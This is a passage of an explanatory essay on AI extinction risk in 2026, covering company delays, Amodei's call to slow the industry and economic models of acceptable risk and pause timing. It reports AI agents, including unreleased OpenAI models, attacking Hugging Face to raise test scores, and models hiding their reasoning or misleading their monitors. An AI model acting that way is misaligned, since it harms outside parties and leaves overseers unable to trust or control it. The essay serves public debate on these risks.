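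### From a slower release to calls for a slower industry

In August 2026, OpenAI delayed its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model was critically dangerous in cyberattacks. Altman wrote that the company had always promised to act if capabilities outran safety. The same month, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its own most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, after deciding to limit its most powerful hacking abilities to trusted testers at first.

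Later that month, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the whole industry should slow down because AI was speeding up the development of its own successors and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a fanatical collective. He feared that a similar swarm could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. He proposed placing outside inspectors inside every leading company, then having democratic countries agree on limits, and finally seeking an agreement with authoritarian countries. Anthropic committed to admitting inspectors, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

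Governments were less receptive. President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", while China's state-run Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, according to Alberto. Amodei could not be close to 71% confident, the figure in the earlier example, that every rival would stop. In November, he still considered a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

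On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest models could be released safely. She cites more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted to stop training new models. The sources said that some models hid their reasoning or gave their monitors a false account of it. Employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety. The report does not include the share of staff who held these views, and anonymous sources who contact a journalist may be more worried than their colleagues.

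OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that it might hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed the first stage of training a recent model to improve security. The attack on Hugging Face, in which unreleased models took part, supports Anthropic's point about internal models. But in the replies Mills reports, neither company addresses the employees' wish for training to stop. After the report appeared, Representative Greg Casar urged his fellow Democrats to prioritize oversight of AI companies and wrote that the American people deserved to hear from these employees directly, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

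### Doubts about the danger and the motive

Some experts reject the premise that AI threatens human survival. Yann LeCun argues that the urge to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence, so a very intelligent machine need not have it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread through society slowly, like earlier technologies, giving institutions time to control it. The incidents of 2026 weaken both arguments somewhat, because the agents attacked outside companies to get higher test scores, without any evolved desire for power and before anyone had released them. However, killing everyone would require far more than breaking into a company's computers.

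Others think the companies benefit from the fear. A product that might end the world sounds powerful, which could appeal to investors. When OpenAI withheld its GPT-2 model in 2019 as too dangerous to release, much of the industry was dismissive, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. Quartz wrote that a warning Amodei published in January 2026 also read as "a positioning statement".

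Fear of extinction could also help the companies with regulators. In 2023, Andrew Ng, who had led AI research at Google and Baidu, accused large technology companies of stirring up this fear to avoid competing with open-source models. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best models' weights private, and in 2026 both warned politicians about powerful models whose weights anyone can download. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that the two companies would benefit from closer scrutiny of such models. Anthropic says it has never sought a ban, according to Willison. The fear that a less careful rival or China will win can also help companies resist regulation, because any rule that slows only American companies then looks dangerous.

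Goedecke answers that people who fear AI have been writing about it since the mid-2000s, when there was no product to sell. Altman's email to Musk was private, so it is also hard to explain as publicity. But a company can profit from a sincere belief. It might fear extinction and still give most attention to the dangers its competitors create. Warnings that harm rivals are therefore weaker evidence of sincerity than sacrifices the company makes itself.

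### When belief changed a decision

Coxon voluntarily gave up his job and valuable shares, a much greater sacrifice than signing a letter that one's chief executive has signed. His case is good evidence that fear of extinction changed a decision, although he may also have had reasons he didn't mention.

The founding of OpenAI is also fairly strong evidence that fear of extinction has driven AI development, because Altman had written about the threat to humanity before he proposed the project and gave his reasons privately at the time. But his email proposing it is about keeping AI out of Google's hands, and he might have wanted to build such a promising technology anyway. *Core views on AI safety* is weaker evidence of what motivated Anthropic's founders, because Anthropic published it two years after its founding. People can build advanced AI without fearing extinction. Meta spent billions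 on large models while LeCun, its chief AI scientist, dismissed the danger. The fear probably affected who built AI and how they organized their companies more than whether anyone built it.

It is harder to attribute the companies' restraint to an expectation of extinction. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model in April 2026 because hackers could misuse it, and OpenAI delayed Astra for a similar reason. Both companies could have made these decisions without fearing extinction. Companies also keep some models private for ordinary reasons. Anthropic said it had never intended to release an internal model called Model 2, and that making such models was standard practice, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

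Altman said the Hugging Face breach forced OpenAI to pause its own training. Amodei had worked on AI's dangers since 2016 but thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones of the time. He came to favor slowing down only after progress accelerated and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. His long-standing fear cannot by itself explain the change, but it may be why he took the attack so seriously, since he admits that an incident in which nobody was hurt is easy to dismiss.

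Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That promise would be easier to judge if Anthropic said in advance what would make it stop. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, came closer to this in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposing that developers agree not to train models beyond a certain level until they had met a specific safety goal, such as a better way to monitor a model's reasoning.

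His main measure would be perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of text, with lower values meaning better predictions. On OpenAI's scale, the logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and is now below 0.8. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at around 0.7. OpenAI published these figures even though showing competitors how advanced its models are puts it at a small disadvantage.

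In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic's models split each word into more fragments, which makes each fragment easier to predict. An Anthropic model would therefore seem closer to the limit than an equally capable OpenAI model. Measuring predictions per character instead would remove that bias, but the companies would still have to agree on the test and let someone check the results.

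## How much extinction risk to accept, and when to build advanced AI

Developers who agree to wait until AI is safe enough still have to decide how much risk to accept. Waiting also delays the possible benefits of advanced AI, such as making people much richer or curing diseases that will otherwise kill them. Economists and philosophers have used models to weigh these benefits against the chance of human extinction. In these models, the highest risk worth accepting ranges from less than 1% to 97%, depending mostly on what benefits AI would bring and whose interests count.

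### Trading income against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year, five times the usual American rate, but adds a 1% chance of extinction for each year people use it. Society has to choose when to switch it off. Jones says he made up the 1% figure.

Let $g$ be the yearly growth, $\delta$ the yearly chance of extinction, and $v$ the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as

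$$\delta v \le g.$$

Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so $v$ is about 6. Another year of AI therefore costs them the equivalent of 6% of their consumption but raises their consumption by 10%. As people get richer, $v$ rises because their lives become more valuable to them and extra money becomes less valuable. They should switch the AI off when $v$ reaches 10.

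How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is 1, every doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount. People should then run the AI for forty years, until they are 55 times richer, and accept a 33% chance of extinction along the way. If $\gamma$ is 2, extra consumption loses its value much faster, and they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk of extinction.

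If the AI carried a 2% risk of extinction each year, the loss from running it for another year would be 12% and the gain only 10%, so people should never switch it on. Doubling the risk from 1% to 2% therefore changes the answer from forty years to none. Experts disagree about the risk by far more than a factor of two, so the model isn't enough to decide what to do.

It does suggest that people who consume more should be more cautious. If $\gamma$ is 2, the average American should accept a risk of up to 1.7% a year in return for 10% growth. Someone who consumes half as much should accept up to 4%, and someone who consumes twice as much only 0.8%.

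### Why longer lives change the answer

In a second model, Jones assumes that the AI might kill everyone when people switch it on, but that if they survive, they never face that risk again. The table shows the highest probability of extinction worth accepting.

| How fast extra consumption loses value | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
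| Slowly ($\gamma$ = 1.01) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Fast ($\gamma$ = 2) | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| Very fast ($\gamma$ = 3) | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Even infinite wealth justifies little risk when $\gamma$ is 2 or more, because there is a limit to how much consumption can improve a life. People do not need a fourth flat-screen television, as Jones (2025) puts it in a set of slides, but they still want more years to enjoy what they have.

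In the last column, AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Jones also discounts the future by 1% a year, so the combined rate falls from 2% to 1.5%. At 2%, the future is worth as much as 50 years of life today, and at 1.5% it is worth about 67. A 25% chance of extinction would reduce the 67 years to 50, so people could accept that risk even if AI made nobody richer.

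This calculation attributes the whole increase in lifespan to AI. If ordinary medicine would halve the death rate a few decades later anyway, AI would only bring the gain forward, and the acceptable risk would be lower. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people. He acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, which would lower all of these figures.

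### How much to spend on reducing the risk

People can also pay to make AI safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger is spread over two decades, Jones calculates that spending 5% of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how well the spending works. In his fuller model, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile in most scenarios, even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight.

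In *Preventing the Terminator scenario*, Klement reports how the best level of spending changes with some of the assumptions. It is still 8.3% of GDP a year if the assumed risk is halved, is 5.9% if the money removes only a fifth of the risk instead of half, and rises to 29.5% if children and grandchildren are counted. Jones told Gilson (2026), who wrote about the research for Stanford's business school, that he could not say exactly what the right number was. The simple version of the argument also works only for small risks. At $10 million a life, removing a 50% risk would be worth $5 million per person, which hardly anyone could pay.

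In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Growiec and Prettner reach a similar conclusion about AI, finding that even an unlikely catastrophe justifies substantial spending on safety. They have also argued that people who expect extinction have less reason to invest in the future.

### Bostrom's argument for people alive now

The philosopher Nick Bostrom helped make the danger of AI widely known with his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he argues that people alive today might reasonably accept a very high risk to get superintelligence. His argument assumes a person-affecting view, which he does not endorse as the whole of morality.

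Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. He objects to comparing AI with Russian roulette because a person who declines to play roulette is safe, whereas about 170,000 people already die every day, and nearly everyone alive now will die within decades unless medicine improves radically.

Suppose a person has 40 years left without superintelligence and would have 400 if it went well. If the chance that it kills everyone is $P$, building it gives her $400(1-P)$ years on average. That equals 40 years when $P$ is 90%, so at any lower risk, building it lengthens her expected life. Bostrom assumes 1,400 years, the average lifespan if people always had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. The break-even risk is then 97%. If AI added only 20 years to the original 40, the break-even risk would be 33%.

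These figures are higher than Jones's mainly because Bostrom assumes much longer lives and does not at first discount distant years. At a discount rate of 3%, an expected 40 years are worth about 18 years today and an expected 1,400 are worth about 33, so the break-even risk falls from 97% to 44%. The argument also assumes that a successful superintelligence would soon provide rejuvenation to everyone, not only its owners.

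### What a year's delay costs

Society could also delay advanced AI, rather than launch it now or never. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, added pauses and safety research to Jones's model and, after correcting an error in the code, found that a pause is sometimes best. Bostrom mainly asks how long the delay should be.

If 1% of people die in a year, a year's delay takes the chance of a very long life away from that 1%. Delay is therefore worthwhile if it cuts the risk from AI by more than about one percentage point. More exactly, let $m_0$ be the yearly chance of dying before superintelligence and $m_1$ the chance afterwards. Waiting a year pays if it lowers $P$ by more than roughly

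$$m_0(1-P)-m_1.$$

The factor $(1-P)$ is there because some of the people who die during the delay would have died in a failed launch anyway. The last term accounts for the ordinary year that everyone else lives before the launch.

The table gives some of Bostrom's results, without discounting. A risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year is 18% after the first year.

| Chance that launching now kills everyone | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
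|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 7 months |
| 20% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 3.9 years |
| 80% | Wait 14 years | Wait 14 years | Wait 4.6 years |

These waits are probably too short, even on Bostrom's own view. To get an average of 40 remaining years, he assumes everyone has a 2.5% chance of dying each year. But 170,000 people die each day, which is only about 0.75% of the world's population a year, because most people face many years of low risk before a few of high risk. Only deaths during the delay count against delaying. At the real death rate, people facing a 20% risk from AI that falls by a tenth each year should wait roughly ten years instead of eight months.

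Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once developers have a finished system to study. In his more detailed scenarios, researchers remove about 30% of the remaining risk in the first four months, and progress slows after a little over a year. When the initial risk is 20%, the best pause after the system is finished is never longer than about sixteen months. He advises developers to reach the capability quickly and then pause before deploying it, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth." This advice assumes that developers can safely hold a finished system while they study it. The unreleased OpenAI models that helped attack Hugging Face in July 2026 are evidence against that assumption.

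Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calculates what an earlier pause might achieve. Gan assumes that developing AI at full speed carries a 75% chance of irreversible loss of control, a figure from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In Gan's scenario, a leading company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows its original development path and finishes no more than a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so repeating the path takes an eighth of its computers instead of half, and much of the rest can continue safety research. The risk falls to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years' services. On any of these views, reducing the risk by 67 percentage points would be well worth a year's delay. But the result depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured.

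Bostrom also warns that a pause could come too early and discredit later ones, move the work to less careful countries, or become permanent. He is most comfortable with a leading developer using its lead to pause, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up.

### Caution, consent and future generations

Few people would toss a coin to double their remaining years if tails meant immediate death. Bostrom allows for this by assuming mild risk aversion, at a level taken from health research. In the example with 40 and 400 years, this assumption lowers the break-even risk from 90% to 82%. Someone who saw no value in living more than another 80 years would accept a risk of no more than 50%. Bostrom rejects that view, arguing that people tire of old age because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure.

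He also recognizes that people's interests differ. An 80-year-old may not live through a ten-year delay, while a healthy 20-year-old almost certainly will. But people do not always want what this reasoning implies. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström calls the case for hurrying abhorrent under present circumstances, though he was 58 when he reviewed the argument and had fewer years to lose than most people.

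A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objects that Bostrom's calculation leaves the decision to a planner and ignores what the people affected want. Bostrom replies that the calculation can inform the choice, whoever ought to make it. A heart patient can refuse surgery, but nobody can opt out of an AI launch that might kill everyone, so the rule for deciding matters a great deal. Suppose three people would accept extinction risks of up to 90%, 50% and 2%. A majority would approve a launch at 50%, but if everyone had to consent, the limit would be 2%. With eight billion people, it would be close to zero. Requiring unanimous consent would also let one person deny a cure to everyone who is dying and would take the risk.

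Counting future generations changes the calculation more than caution does. Another commenter points out that, by Bostrom's reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. If five generations in a row had each taken a 50% risk of extinction, humanity's chance of surviving would have been about 3%.

Jones finds that giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk, as long as AI does not lengthen lives. With $\gamma$ at 3, people should accept only a 0.9% risk of extinction, even for infinite consumption. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91%. It is this high mostly because Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so longer lives make the population grow faster forever and far more people benefit. If the number of births each year is fixed instead, doubling life expectancy only doubles the population, and the acceptable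 risk is at most 50%.

### How other dangers affect the timing

Someone who cares only about humanity's survival has a different reason to hurry, because something else could cause extinction during a delay. Deaths from old age in that time don't threaten humanity's survival, since the people who die leave descendants. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs this background risk against the risk of launching AI. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and adds that selfish people should accept even more.

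The earlier formula covers this case if $m_0$ and $m_1$ stand for the extinction hazard before and after superintelligence. Suppose that launching superintelligence now carries a 20% risk, that this risk falls by a tenth each year, and that a successful launch would end all other dangers. If war and engineered disease carry a hazard of 1% a year, humanity's chance of surviving is best if it waits about eight years. At 0.1% a year, it should wait 29 years. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that natural dangers alone amount to less than one in 870,000 a year. If those were the only other dangers, humanity should wait more than ninety years.

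For people who count only those alive now, the background hazard adds to ordinary deaths. A 1% annual hazard would raise expected deaths during a year's delay from about 0.75% of people to about 1.75%.

This argument depends on superintelligence removing the other dangers. If it left them unchanged, delay would not reduce humanity's expected survival. If it made war or engineered disease more likely, delay would prolong the safer period, which would help humanity even if AI itself became no safer. Two people who both expect extinction within a century may therefore disagree about how soon to build superintelligence. Someone who expects a nuclear war that it could prevent has a reason to hurry, while someone who expects AI to cause the catastrophe does not.

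The danger could also rise during the delay. Weaker AI systems might help people make biological weapons before anyone launches a superintelligence. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, doubling the death rate during that period shortens the best pause from sixteen months to less than seven. Effective anti-aging treatments would lengthen the best pause, because fewer people would die during it.

### Whether faster growth is safer

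Leopold Aschenbrenner and the economist Philip Trammell have since revised Aschenbrenner's model of risk and wealth, which Thorstad had criticized. They argue that faster technological progress across the board usually improves humanity's chance of long-term survival, even if it raises the danger for a while.

Suppose a stage of technology has a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year and lasts a century, so the total chance of catastrophe during that stage is about 10%. If progress is twice as fast, the stage lasts fifty years and the chance is about 5%. If progress stops at that stage, the risk never ends and a catastrophe eventually becomes certain. Jones's models leave out this continuing risk, because in them people are safe from extinction if they never use the AI.

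Faster progress helps only if a safer stage lies ahead. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect one for the same reason as in the earlier model, which is that richer societies will spend more on safety. They now assume that new technology always adds danger, that a society can reduce the danger by spending its extra income on safety, and that a single planner chooses the best amount to spend. $\gamma$ must be greater than 1 for the hazard to eventually fall fast enough that lasting survival is possible.

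In their simulation, the risk is now about 0.1% a year and peaks in about 25 years, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by only 0.7 percentage points. If the jump itself added a little over one percentage point of risk, the benefit would disappear.

The result applies to all technologies advancing together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that supporting vaccines while discouraging the engineering of pathogens may improve safety more than speeding up or slowing down everything. Their model therefore gives little support for accelerating AI alone, particularly if safety research does not keep up. It also applies less clearly if superintelligence is dangerous mainly when people first build it, because going faster may then only make the same risk arrive sooner. In the 2025 version, they still conclude that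 the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and may be high.

They think the revised model avoids Thorstad's criticism, and it does make technology rather than consumption the source of the danger. But it still assumes a sensible planner. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objects that countries, however rich, build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered. Competition between AI companies raises the same problem, and *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that the danger depends partly on market structure.

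Another objection, in the comments on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, is that stagnation might be better if the hazard is still low but growth would raise it to a high peak. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's figures partly support this. If freezing technology today kept the hazard at 0.1% a year, humanity would be slightly safer than with continued growth for the first two or three centuries, but less safe after that. Nearly everyone made safer by growth would be born long after everyone alive today had died.
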